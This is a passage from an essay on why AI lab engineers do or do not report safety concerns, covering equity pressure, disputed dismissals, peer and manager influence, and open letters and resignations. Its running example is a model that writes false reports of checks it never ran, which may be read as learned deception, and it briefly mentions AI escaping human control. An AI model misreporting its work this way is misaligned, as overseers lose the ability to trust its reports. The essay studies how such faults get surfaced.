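An engineer's interests as a shareholder and as an employee can conflict. Suppose, using invented figures, that an engineer has $1 million in vested shares and $2 million in unvested shares. Reporting a problem would cause a two-week delay that reduces the lab's value by 0.1%, which would cost the engineer $3,000. Keeping quiet carries a 2% chance of a scandal that would cut the lab's value by 10%, for an expected loss of $6,000. As a shareholder, the engineer should report the problem. But if reporting it raises the chance of dismissal by 5 percentage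 points, the expected loss of unvested shares is $100,000, which is far larger than either loss from a lower share price.

The timing of share sales matters too. Google DeepMind staff hold shares in Alphabet, a listed company, and can sell vested shares within its trading rules. Staff at private labs usually have to wait for a company-arranged sale or a public listing. In October 2025, Reuters reported that current and former OpenAI employees had sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a company valuation of $500 billion. Just before such a sale, thousands of people have a financial reason to hope that nobody finds anything wrong. A listing would let staff sell shares and diversify their savings, which should weaken that motive, but usually only after a lock-up period of about six months. Until then, they would see the share price react to incidents without being able to sell.

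A company can use equity to control what former employees say about it. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI employees had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company or risk losing their vested equity. The agreement also barred them from disclosing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign and expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth.

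OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back equity. A day later, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the promise.

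The agreements applied to people who were leaving, but they could easily have affected those who stayed. An engineer who might someday want to warn the public would have to do so before resigning or give up the money. Former colleagues are also one of the best sources of information about what happens to people who object, and if they can't speak, current staff have to guess. OpenAI never carried out the threat, but that is only limited reassurance, because it would have had no need to if the threat kept everyone quiet.

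### Dismissals after dissent

A dismissal is much more visible than a lost bonus, and the reason for it is often disputed. Google and Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, parted ways in December 2020 after a conflict over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation after she set conditions for staying. Two months later, Google fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, who had criticized its treatment of Gebru. Google said Mitchell had moved confidential files out of the company. Several people Ali and colleagues interviewed cited Gebru's departure as evidence of the risk they ran, although many of them worked elsewhere.

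OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024. He said the company accused him of leaking information and also told him that a major reason for the firing was a memo he had sent to the board about weak security. OpenAI responded that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

The best-documented recent case began around the start of October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. As CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported, the company's first explanation was that they had broken its rules on such information. The three disputed this in public a week later. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) sets out their accounts:

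- **Balesni**, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, said that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He denied sharing its intellectual property.
- **Korbak** was the technical contact for METR's investigation of the break-in. He said that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he communicated with METR, and had given no details.
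- **Wang** said that the stated reason was access to an executive's email. She had once needed the access for work, she said, and could not get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI said that all three of the safety researchers it fired had violated its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company also denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out, but gave no more specific reason. Roose and Newton (2026) reported on October 23 in *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well* that Balesni and Korbak still maintained that they had lost their jobs for putting safety before the company's short-term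 interests.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Companies usually have legal and privacy reasons to say little about a dismissal, and people who work with outside evaluators handle a lot of sensitive material, so they have more opportunities to break a rule. But if most employees break such a rule occasionally, a manager can use it against any who become a nuisance. It would help to know whether OpenAI has also dismissed people who broke the same rules but had never criticized it.

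Colleagues have to judge their own risk without knowing any of this. An engineer with $2 million in unvested shares might think there is a 30% chance that dissent was the real reason and, if so, a 10% chance that the company would treat other critics similarly. The expected loss from speaking up would then be 3% of $2 million, or $60,000. The engineer could therefore decide to keep quiet even while thinking that the company is probably telling the truth.

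An unexplained dismissal may also deter more behavior than the company intends. Staff who know that someone lost their job for copying a particular kind of file need only avoid copying such files. If they know only that the dismissal had something to do with outside evaluators, the safest course is to talk less to outside evaluators. In their letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three researchers warned that the dismissals had already had a chilling effect. They are not neutral witnesses, but research on outcome expectancies would predict the effect they described.

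Public disputes are a poor guide to how often people lose their jobs for dissenting, because a concern that a lab handles well rarely makes the news. There are no published figures on how many employees raised concerns at any of these companies and kept their jobs. Resignations don't show how often labs punish dissent either. Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, interviewed a safety lead who had quit OpenAI and who called its culture broken. His departure shows that he was unhappy enough to leave, but it doesn't show that the company punished him.

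### Would rewards invite false alarms?

If labs rewarded engineers for raising concerns, they would probably get more reports of faults that don't exist. How much this matters depends on how sure engineers currently have to be before they report something.

Suppose an engineer gains B if a report turns out to be right and loses L if it turns out to be wrong, and nothing happens to those who keep quiet. An engineer who thinks only of these consequences will report a problem when the chance p that it is real satisfies:

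p > L ÷ (B + L)

If a confirmed report earns a little credit (B = 1) and a false alarm is embarrassing (L = 3), the engineer needs to be more than 75% sure of a fault to benefit from reporting it. The lab should want reports at much lower confidence. If reviewing a report costs $500 in staff time and catching a real fault early saves $100,000, a report is worth having whenever the chance of a fault is above 0.5%. (All these values are invented.) At 0.5%, the lab would break even with 199 false alarms for each real fault.

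Reviewers' time limits how many reports they can read. If 200 reports arrive in a week and the safety team can read only 20, a report of a real fault has a 10% chance of being read unless somebody sorts the reports first.

Experience with software security is a reason for caution about paying cash for safety reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used open-source program curl, ended its payments for security flaws in January 2026 after a flood of worthless reports, many of them written with AI. The program had paid only for real flaws, but people still sent worthless reports because doing so took almost no effort and they hoped to be paid. A lab's own engineers would probably behave better because they have reputations to protect, but they can also generate a plausible report in a minute.

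Money may also discourage some conscientious people from reporting. In a large survey experiment published in 2010, the legal scholars Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel compared ways of encouraging employees to report illegal conduct. They found that payment could be unnecessary, or even counterproductive, when people already felt a strong moral duty to report. If, to protect patients, an engineer reports false claims about hospital software, an offer of $500 could make the report look self-interested.

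It would be easier to reduce the penalty for being wrong than to raise the reward. In the example, cutting L from 3 to 0.1 would lower the engineer's threshold from 75% to about 9%. To reach the same threshold by raising the reward, the lab would have to increase B from 1 to 30. The lab could reduce the penalty by never counting an honestly reported false alarm against anyone in a performance review.

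A lab could also reward the work behind a report, whatever the report turns out to show. The engineer might receive the same credit for attaching the six logs and running 300 more tests, whether the cause was a deceptive model or a logging fault. Requiring that work would discourage careless reports, but requiring too much would exclude people who have only a hunch, like the GPT-4o testers. The lab would still need a place for them to send a two-line message.

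If a lab punishes whoever introduced a fault, that person, who is often the first to find it, has the strongest motive to hide it. It makes more sense to punish concealment, such as deleting six runs from a test report, and not honest mistakes. In Treviño and Youngblood's experiment, the people punished were offenders, and students could see why. A lab could make its own practice just as clear by telling all its engineers each month which concerns colleagues had raised and what the safety team found. It could also thank engineers by name, with their permission, including anyone who spent two days investigating a logging fault.

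## Peers, teams and professional communities

When a lab thanks engineers by name for raising concerns, it changes how they expect the lab to respond to concerns. Engineers also learn from colleagues what their team normally does. A newcomer who sees testers send odd results to the safety team will probably do the same. If the testers instead rerun a bad test until it comes out clean, the newcomer may copy that, even though nobody has offered a reward for it.

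### Learning from the people nearby

The criminologist Edwin Sutherland called this kind of learning differential association. He argued in the first half of the twentieth century that people learn crime as they learn anything else, from those they deal with most. In *A Contingency Framework for Understanding Ethical Decision Making in Marketing* (1985), O. C. Ferrell and Larry Gresham applied the idea to business decisions and added a second influence, opportunity, meaning conditions that reward a behavior or remove barriers to it.

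The engineer with the six false reports can easily suppress them because nobody else has seen the logs. If the test software copied every log to the safety team, most of that opportunity would disappear, whatever habits the engineer had picked up from colleagues, and a lab can usually change its software faster than its staff's habits.

Mary Zey-Ferrell and O. C. Ferrell had already tested both influences in *Role-Set Configuration and Opportunity as Predictors of Unethical Behavior in Organizations* (1982). They surveyed executives at advertising agencies and managers at the companies that hired the agencies. Respondents described their own questionable conduct, their opportunities for it, and what they thought their peers and top managers did. In *Encouraging employees to report unethical conduct internally*, Mayer, Nurmohamed and colleagues (2013) report that in this study and a similar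 one from 1979, what managers thought their peers did predicted their own misconduct better than their personal beliefs or those of top management.

Ferrell and Gresham expected peers to matter more where people see a lot of each other and little of the executives, and executives to matter more where they are closely involved in the work. An engineer at an AI lab probably talks to teammates every hour and rarely, if ever, to the chief executive.

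However, the surveys may overstate how much peers influence each other. People tend to assume that others think and act as they do, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. An executive who pads expense claims may believe that everyone does. Such assumptions would produce a strong correlation between a person's conduct and their view of their peers' conduct, even if the peers had no influence.

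Peers may also affect whether an engineer reports misconduct. Mayer and colleagues analyzed replies from 6,554 employees at 16 manufacturing and technology companies who had seen misconduct in the past year, 51% of whom had reported it. Reporting correlated at 0.16 with how ethically they thought their coworkers behaved and at 0.18 with how ethically they thought their supervisor did, so the link with peers was not clearly stronger than the link with supervisors. A supervisor's good example went with more reporting mainly where coworkers behaved well too.

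Mayer and colleagues then tried to produce the same pattern in an experiment. They told 116 working adults (average age 20.5) that they were on a virtual team of six competing for $300, and that nobody was allowed to use the internet. The experimenter controlled the five teammates' accounts. One teammate boasted about looking up the answer on an iPhone, and three others then either objected ("We should follow the instructions we were given") or cheered ("Great idea"). When the experimenter later asked whether any issues had come up, 47% of the participants mentioned the cheating.

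The teammates' reaction made no significant difference by itself. But when they objected, the odds of a report were roughly three times as high under a leader who had asked the team to do things the right way as under one who had talked only about winning. When they cheered, the leader's message had no significant effect. The result was only just significant, and some participants may have thought their teammates had dealt with the matter by objecting.

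Participants in the experiment whose teammates objected were also less afraid of retaliation, and this fear helped to explain who reported. A sense that reporting was futile helped to explain neither who reported nor the difference between teams. This is some evidence against the view that apathy keeps more people quiet than fear does, although people doing a single task with strangers have had little chance to see reports ignored. At a lab, a colleague who looks at the six logs and says "we should tell someone" might reassure the engineer more than a speech from the team lead.

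### Three groups an engineer might look to

A reference group is the set of people whose views and conduct a person uses as a standard. An engineer at an AI lab has at least three: the product team, the safety team and researchers outside the lab. The first two both count as "local" in Victor and Cullen's locus of analysis, but they may interpret the same problem differently. The product team may see a model's false reports as a nuisance to fix after launch, while the safety team may see them as a sign that the model has learned to deceive.

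If differential association is right, the product team has a large advantage. Say the engineer spends 30 hours a week with the product team, two with the safety team and one reading outside research, and that these groups would report 10%, 80% and 90% of such results. Weighted by hours, the average is about 17%. If a safety evaluator joined the product team, and the engineer spent ten of the 30 hours with the evaluator instead, the average would rise to 38%. (The numbers are invented, and Sutherland did not think that hours were all that mattered. One colleague whom the engineer admires could easily outweigh five others.)

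An evaluator who spends six months eating lunch with the product team may also start to think that the safety team worries too much. Labs that place evaluators inside product teams would probably need to keep them in regular contact with other evaluators too.

Outside researchers can give the engineer a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's launch date. But the engineer usually can't show them the logs, so they can only say what they think of deceptive models in general. They also disagree about whether a 1.5% error rate is excellent or alarming, so an engineer can find respected people to support either keeping quiet or reporting. When the engineer chooses the reference group to suit the decision, the group has much less influence than it appears to.

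### Reporting a peer

Colleagues may admire someone who reports a problem but not want to work with them. *Peer Reporting of Unethical Behavior* (Treviño and Victor, 1992) describes two scenario studies in which people who saw a peer reporter as highly ethical also saw that person as unlikable. Being disliked is a penalty for an engineer who needs those colleagues' help, even if the lab's managers never punish anyone.

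Treviño and Victor expected peer reporting to be more acceptable when the misconduct threatens the group's interests and when the group treats reporting as part of its members' role. Their scenario studies gave mixed support, with different results in the two settings, and a workplace survey gave some further support. Before the release, the first condition works against the engineer, because reporting threatens the team's launch while the false reports don't yet threaten anything. A lab has more control over the second condition. If the job description of everyone who runs tests includes sending anomalies to the safety team, colleagues have little reason to resent someone for doing it.

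Whether people report wrongdoing also depends on who did it. An earlier meta-analysis had found, surprisingly, that people were more willing to report someone close to them. In *Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing*, Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis (2022) suspected that it had mixed psychological closeness with hierarchical closeness. They combined 22 experiments, with 4,316 participants in total, in which researchers randomly assigned people to read about a close or distant wrongdoer.

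Psychological closeness, such as friendship, lowered people's intention to report (d = −0.46, 95% interval −0.64 to −0.27), while closeness in rank raised it (d = 0.34, interval 0.23 to 0.46). Here d is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. The two effects partly canceled out, leaving a borderline overall effect of −0.21.

The table turns these figures into percentages. It assumes that half of all witnesses would report a superior they aren't close to, that intentions follow a normal distribution, and that the two effects simply add up:

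| Wrongdoer | Witnesses who would report |
|---|---|
| Superior, not close | 50% |
| Peer, not close | 63% |
| Peer and friend | 45% |
| Superior and friend | 32% |

On these assumptions, friendship more than cancels the advantage of equal rank. This is a problem for any organization, because people mostly make friends with colleagues at their own level. The last assumption is the weakest, because Batolas and colleagues left the combined effect of the two kinds of closeness to future research.

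The results for rank are more consistent than those for psychological closeness. All seven estimates for rank were positive and differed no more than chance would explain, but most compared a peer with a superior, so they may mainly measure reluctance to report a boss. None covered a witness who outranked the wrongdoer. The 16 estimates for closeness ranged from −1.34, among cadets at a Philippine military academy, to 0.11, in a study that treated people of the same gender as close. All the experiments measured what people said they would do, and a real friend is probably harder to report than one in a written scenario.

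Bergemann and Aven (2023), in *Whistleblowing and Group Affiliation*, studied how group cohesion affects whistleblowing, using a 2010 survey of 42,020 US federal employees and a separate experiment with written scenarios. People in more cohesive groups were less likely to report wrongdoing by a member of their own group but more likely to report wrongdoing by an outsider. Bergemann and Aven attribute the greater willingness to report outsiders to support from the group and less fear of retaliation.

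A close-knit product team could therefore be the worst place to report problems with its own model but a good place to report problems with another team's. A lab that responded by making its teams less friendly would lose that benefit, and probably some good engineers. Having teams test each other's models would make better use of the finding, but it could also create lasting conflict, because a team that finds several faults in another team's model can expect close scrutiny of its own.

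### When the "wrongdoer" is a model

In these studies a person had done something wrong, whereas in the hypothetical case the model produced the false reports. The closest person to a wrongdoer is the teammate who trained the model, and that teammate probably didn't know the reports were false. The engineer can say "the model's reports describe checks that it never ran" without accusing anyone, so friendship might discourage reporting less than it did in the experiments.

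Reporting a fault in a model may still hurt the teammate who trained it. The report could delay a launch that the teammate has worked towards for months, and colleagues will ask who trained the model. If the lab responds to a fault by first asking whose model it is, reporting the model amounts to reporting the teammate. A junior engineer may also hesitate to question a model that a famous researcher trained, even though the researcher's rank has no bearing on whether the model is faulty.

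Two of the experiments that Batolas and colleagues collected come fairly close to this situation. In one, software engineers in China read about a failing project whose team leader had asked everyone to hide its state from senior management. Closeness had an effect of −0.61, which means that if half would have reported the problem without a close relationship, only about 27% would have done so with one. In the other, a colleague had falsely exaggerated how well a new medical device detected cancer in children, and closeness had an effect of only −0.12. Perhaps participants cared more about sick children than about loyalty, which would fit Jones's account of moral intensity, but the difference could also be due to the participants, who were very different in the two studies. In both, someone had knowingly misled people. The evidence doesn't cover an honest teammate with a faulty model, so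 −0.46 is at best a rough guide to that case.

Friendship may also change whom the engineer tells, because it makes a private conversation with the teammate easier. That conversation is often a good idea, since the person who trained the model may recognize the fault at once. Bergemann and Aven note that telling a friend who has no authority to deal with wrongdoing does not count as whistleblowing. The teammate is an odd case because they can retrain the model but have no power over the release, and they have a strong reason to ask for a little more time.

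The engineer could avoid choosing between the friend and the safety team by telling the friend first and agreeing on a date. The engineer might say, "I'm sending these to the safety team on Thursday. Do you want to write it up with me?" This lets the friend share the credit and makes the report much less of a betrayal.

### Private worry and public silence

An engineer can also misjudge what colleagues think. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Miller, 2023) reviews research on groups whose members systematically misread their peers' attitudes, feelings or private behavior. In the familiar example, no student understands a lecture, but each keeps quiet for fear of asking a stupid question, sees no other hands raised, and concludes that the others have understood.

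Something similar could easily happen in a release meeting. The team lead shows a slide that mentions "occasional inaccuracies in task summaries" and asks if anyone has concerns. Six of the ten engineers in the room are uneasy, and each would say so if they thought at least three others felt the same. Each knows that their own calm expression hides some worry but takes everyone else's at face value. All six guess that at most one colleague agrees with them, so nobody speaks.

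An anonymous vote before the discussion would solve this. If the vote showed that six people were uneasy, each would know that five others agreed, and all six would speak. The vote would help much less if only two were uneasy, because they would learn that they really were in a small minority. They might still be right about the model, and the team would need more test runs to correct a mistake about the false reports, since a vote can only correct mistakes about colleagues' opinions.

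In large organizations the problem has a different cause. People can't watch everyone, so they judge general opinion from the colleagues they notice, who are often atypical. Miller describes studies of prisons in which guards and inmates each overestimated their peers' hostility to the other side. The hardliners on each side tended to speak for it. Students at Vassar, a liberal American college, instead overestimated how liberal their peers were, apparently because the most liberal students and teachers were the most vocal.

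Staff at AI labs may therefore overestimate or underestimate how much their colleagues worry about safety. Where the most vocal people want to ship products, worried engineers will think they are alone. If prominent researchers constantly talk about catastrophe, staff may assume that many colleagues are watching for danger and leave it to them. An engineer who overestimates everyone else's vigilance has less reason to send the six logs.

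### The July 2026 letter

Staff can correct such misreadings by stating their views openly. Google and OpenAI employees made this argument in an earlier letter about military AI. They accused government officials of trying to divide the companies with a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

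On July 28, 2026, a much larger group of AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. An opinion becomes common knowledge when everyone holds it, knows that the others hold it, and knows that the others know this. The six uneasy engineers in the meeting lack this knowledge of one another's views.

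Published signature counts differ because people kept signing. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the first day's count in its title. The letter listed 1,171 on July 29, and Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 the same day. Willison quoted 1,324 at the start of August. By September 9, KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'*, a CNN story, reported nearly 1,400.

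CNN also described the letter as a call to regulate AI and slow it down, which goes further than the text. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option to slow down later and said competition made it hard for any company or country to do so alone.

Signing the open letter was not much of a rebellion, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's vice president for AI safety and alignment. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI agreed that the world might someday need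 to pace AI development, and offered to help the US government and other labs build the means to do so.

By comparison, The Hill reported that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a letter in 2024, six of them anonymously. They criticized the companies directly, complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking, and asked for a culture of open criticism. The jump from 13 names to more than 1,300 may show that people sign readily when their bosses and colleagues have both signed, as Mayer and colleagues would predict. It doesn't show that fear has disappeared, because the two letters had different aims and organizers.

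The July letter probably corrected the mistaken belief among engineers at these companies that hardly anyone there worried about the speed of AI progress. But a colleague who signed it may still object to delaying Tuesday's release over six logs. It is much easier to worry in public about the whole industry than about a colleague's model, because worrying about the industry doesn't require anyone on the team to change plans.

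### Coxon, Hubinger and the November report

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on September 8 that he had left Anthropic. "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives," he wrote on X. He also said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Coxon's post drew attention after Evan Hubinger, a more senior researcher who had stayed at Anthropic, publicly agreed with it. Hubinger wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at under 10% over the next decade, and said that Anthropic meant well but had no plan for AI that could escape human control. He soon clarified that, according to the company's risk report, current AI had little chance of gaining such power. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had always been open about AI's benefits and risks, and that its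 models had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry.

The published account contains no evidence that the clarification was a retreat under pressure. Both statements can be true, since one concerns present models and the other concerns the next ten years. Hubinger was also still warning publicly about the danger later in September, when, as Mills noted, he quoted an essay by Amodei and wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast "for us to keep safe". This shows that a prominent employee at Anthropic could voice general alarm when the chief executive largely agreed with him. It doesn't show how easily a junior engineer could report an unwelcome test result without similar standing or support.

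The people who spoke to Mills in November were less open, and she did not name them. Her report described arguments inside Anthropic and OpenAI about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Several employees of frontier companies said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Some staff thought researchers could still find a way to control the most advanced models, but others weren't convinced.

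OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and pointed out that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

Two dozen sources are enough to show a serious disagreement, but not how many employees are on each side. Worried people have more reason to call a reporter than contented ones do, and some of the sources worked outside the companies. The complaint about executives is also hard to reconcile with the July letter, which several of those executives had signed. The executives may sign letters but ignore the risks when a release is due. Or staff may underestimate their leaders' doubts because they hear about launches every day and about those doubts only occasionally. In the second case, staff are misreading their leaders rather than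 their peers, and a frank conversation would help more than another letter.

### What a resignation changes

When a worried employee resigns in public, outsiders can't see the company's test logs, but they can see that someone with inside knowledge has given up a good job. That makes the warning more believable than an opinion that required no sacrifice. How much outsiders learn depends on what the person can reveal. CNN observed that Coxon's concerns were not new. His post showed the public how strongly some insiders felt and prompted Hubinger to speak publicly, but it contained little that an outside expert could check.

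The resignation also removes a dissenter from the group that stays. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that the people who care most about an organization's quality are often the first to leave when it declines, and that those who remain are less likely to complain. Nobody seems to have measured this directly at AI labs. The invented hiring example, in which losing ten cautious engineers made only a small difference, assumed that each engineer decides alone.

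When engineers watch each other before deciding whether to speak up, the loss of one can keep many others silent. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described in 1978 how a crowd's behavior can depend on a single member. His model could be applied to a lab with ten worried engineers. The first speaks up without encouragement, the second speaks once one person has spoken, the third once two have, and so on, until all ten have spoken. If the first engineer quietly resigns, none of the other nine speaks, although they are as worried as before. If the sixth resigns instead, five speak and the last four stay silent.

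A public resignation could have the opposite effect. If the second engineer counts the departing colleague's statement as one person speaking, the chain starts again, and all nine who remain may speak. But they may also notice that the speaker no longer works there and conclude that people who speak up also leave. Hubinger's reply to Coxon was useful partly because it showed that someone could agree with the person who had left and still keep his job.

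Anthropic was founded by a group of employees who left OpenAI over safety concerns. Their departure moved cautious people from one lab to another, where they became each other's reference group. That may have made the industry more careful, or it may have added a competitor to the race that Coxon later complained about. Either way, the employees who stayed at OpenAI lost the influence of these cautious colleagues.

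When an engineer resigns over a company's whole direction, the public warning may be worth the loss of that person inside the lab, especially if managers had already stopped listening. But if an engineer resigned over the six false reports without being able to show the logs, the public would learn almost nothing, and the lab would lose the one person who knew where to look. If the engineer has to leave for other reasons, it would help to first give a named colleague the logs and the date of the next test.

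## Managers, executives and the power to stop a release

Colleagues can encourage an engineer to raise a safety concern, but usually only managers and executives can delay a release. They can also keep a concern from going further. They influence the engineer through their instructions, through conduct that shows what they want to hear, and through their formal authority over releases. These influences can conflict. For example, a chief executive may be willing to stop the release of a faulty model while a team lead several levels down tells the engineer to leave the six false reports out of the write-up.

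### Direct instructions

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers that they were helping with a study of memory. He asked them to give another man increasingly strong electric shocks whenever he made a mistake. The volunteers didn't know the shocks were fake. *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* reports that everyone in the baseline study went up to 300 volts, and 65% continued to the maximum of 450. Psychiatrists had predicted that only 1% would obey, according to *On the dynamics of disobedience* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2017).

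A team lead who wants a finding left out asks for something much milder, a misleading report. Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange studied a similar request in *To Defy or Not to Defy* (2012). A researcher told 149 students at a Dutch university, one at a time, about his plans for a study of sensory deprivation. He said that people in an earlier study had panicked and hallucinated, and that he had refused to let some of them stop. He then asked each student to write a message recruiting fellow students that used words such as "exciting" and "superb" and didn't mention the dangers. The room where the students wrote the message also had a mailbox and forms for reporting the study anonymously to a research committee.

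The experimenters described the same situation to 138 other students and asked what they would do, and what the average student would do:

| | What students did | What others predicted for themselves | What others predicted for the average student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed | 76.5% | 3.6% | 18.8% |
| Refused, but did not report | 14.1% | 31.9% | 43.9% |
| Reported the study | 9.4% | 64.5% | 37.3% |

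The share of students who predicted that they would report the study was about seven times the share who did. Their predictions about their peers were more realistic, but still far too optimistic. A lab that asks its engineers whether they would report a faulty model should therefore expect more of them to say yes than would actually report it.

Of the 14 students who reported the study, nine had first written the message as instructed, so obeying an instruction doesn't always mean suppressing a concern. An engineer could likewise accept the team lead's wording and then quietly send the logs to the safety team.

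Bocchiaro and Zimbardo's 2017 experiment, with 600 students in Italy, tested what makes refusal easier. It used a similar request but measured only whether students refused, not whether they reported anything. Among 100 students who read a description of the situation, 86% predicted that they would refuse. Among 100 who faced it, 21% did. As Bocchiaro and Zimbardo acknowledge, asking "What would you do?" may have hinted that something was wrong, so the real gap could be smaller. The other 400 students faced the same request with one change:

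- Two other students in the room objected and refused: 76% refused.
- The researcher also wanted the student to attend a series of long meetings: 59% refused.
- The student had just turned down an outrageous request from a different professor: 42% refused.
- The researcher mentioned that the previous student had refused: 26% refused.

The last figure is not significantly higher than 21%, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −7 to 17 percentage points, so a modest effect is still possible. This result is a reason to doubt that monthly news of other people's reports would embolden an engineer as much as one colleague objecting in the meeting would.

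Students who scored one standard deviation higher on authoritarian attitudes had odds of refusing about a third lower, and this effect did not differ significantly between conditions. The result looks more like two separate effects than the interaction Treviño predicted, but a real interaction could have gone undetected here too.

Professionals sometimes obey as readily as students who meet a researcher once and have little reason to trust their own judgment over his. In a 1966 experiment by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling, an unknown "doctor" telephoned 22 hospital nurses and told them to give a patient twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Hospital rules forbade this, but 21 of them were about to do it when the researchers stepped in. When Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson tried something similar in 1977 with a drug the nurses knew, and let them talk to colleagues, only 2 of 18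 complied. Engineers are more like the second group, since they usually understand their own test logs better than the team lead does and can ask a colleague about them. That advantage shrinks if the team lead says that people with access to more information have already looked into the problem.

Psychologists also disagree about why Milgram's volunteers obeyed. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that the volunteers believed in the research and wanted to help the scientist. In Jerry Burger's partial replication of the experiment, nobody continued after the fourth and last prompt, the one closest to a plain order: "You have no other choice, you must go on." If Haslam and Reicher are right, a blunt instruction to hide a finding may provoke resistance. An executive could get much more cooperation from people who joined the lab for its mission by arguing that a careful lab must release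 first to keep a careless rival from taking the lead.

### What leaders seem to want

Most managers who would rather not hear about a problem never say so. A team lead may sigh when the engineer mentions the six runs, or ask "Is this a blocker?" in a tone that shows the expected answer is no. The engineer decides whether to pursue the problem without any instruction, and the team lead can truthfully say that nobody was told to keep quiet.

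Researchers call the opposite conduct ethical leadership. An ethical leader behaves well personally and promotes good conduct among staff by talking about it, rewarding it and disciplining people who fall short. In *How low does ethical leadership flow?*, Mayer, Kuenzi and colleagues (2009) took the view that both top managers and immediate supervisors matter, and tested whether top managers influence employees through their supervisors. They surveyed 904 employees and 195 managers in 195 departments about group deviance, such as falsifying expense reports, and voluntary helpfulness within the group.

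Employees were less deviant and more helpful in departments with more ethical top managers and supervisors. As predicted, top managers influenced employees through the supervisors. Mayer and colleagues explain this partly by imitation, since supervisors copy the people who control their promotions, and employees copy their supervisors. They also suggest that people who feel fairly treated want to give something back.

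As a hypothetical example, suppose each level of management in a large lab passes on half of any improvement in the conduct of the level above. If the chief executive's conduct improved by 1 point, department heads would improve by 0.5 and team leads by 0.25. If a department head passed on nothing, the engineers below would see no change, even if the chief executive often talked about safety.

The 2009 survey can't establish that leaders cause good conduct, because a well-behaved department also makes its managers look good. It also didn't measure whether people raised concerns. AI labs may differ too, since their chief executives often address staff directly at company meetings and in public posts. Even so, the engineer will mention the six runs to the team lead without the chief executive present.

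Staff probably learn more from decisions that require leaders to give something up than from speeches. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's new monitoring had a compute overhead of about 20%. Employees who compete for computing time would notice that, and it is hard to dismiss as public relations.

Other decisions are harder to interpret. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this, saying the team remained. An employee who hears only about the reorganization may conclude that executives care less about such risks, even if the same people still do the same work under a different manager. Leaders who want staff to conclude otherwise have to explain which duties moved and who now receives concerns about them.

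### What software staff feel able to do

Leaders' intentions matter less to the engineer than whether speaking up seems to work. Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, surveyed 217 people who worked in software, and 123 of them (57%) said that their employer's software raised ethical issues. Those 123 answered further questions about what they could do:

- 61% felt that their opinions on these issues were valued.
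- 25% could rarely or never intervene.
- 19% rarely or never gave their views to more senior colleagues.
- 27% said that sharing their views rarely or never influenced the product.

These answers are less bleak than those of the AI engineers Vlasceanu and colleagues interviewed, who all saw harms but felt unable to act on them. A quarter is still a large minority, and these people had already noticed a problem. Of the 181 respondents to a separate question, 38% said their employer had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical.

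People who often spoke to senior colleagues were also more likely to say that their views changed the product (a correlation of 0.585). Persistence may work, but it is just as plausible that people speak more often when their managers listen, or that confident people overestimate their influence. Only the first explanation would be a reason for a lab to simply urge engineers to speak up more.

Time pressure again seems important. Only 22 respondents said release deadlines got the most consideration in decisions about new features, but 14 of them said this interfered with ethics. Many more, 103 of 180, said quality came first. That should help engineers who present ethical problems as product faults, as Kate did in Ali and colleagues' interviews.

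We can learn little about frontier labs from the survey. Olson and colleagues recruited respondents through a paid online panel. About a third lived in Africa, and the most common ethical worry among all respondents was privacy. Women and Black respondents were more likely to feel that their opinions were valued, but gender and race overlapped so much with country in this sample that it is hard to tell which mattered.

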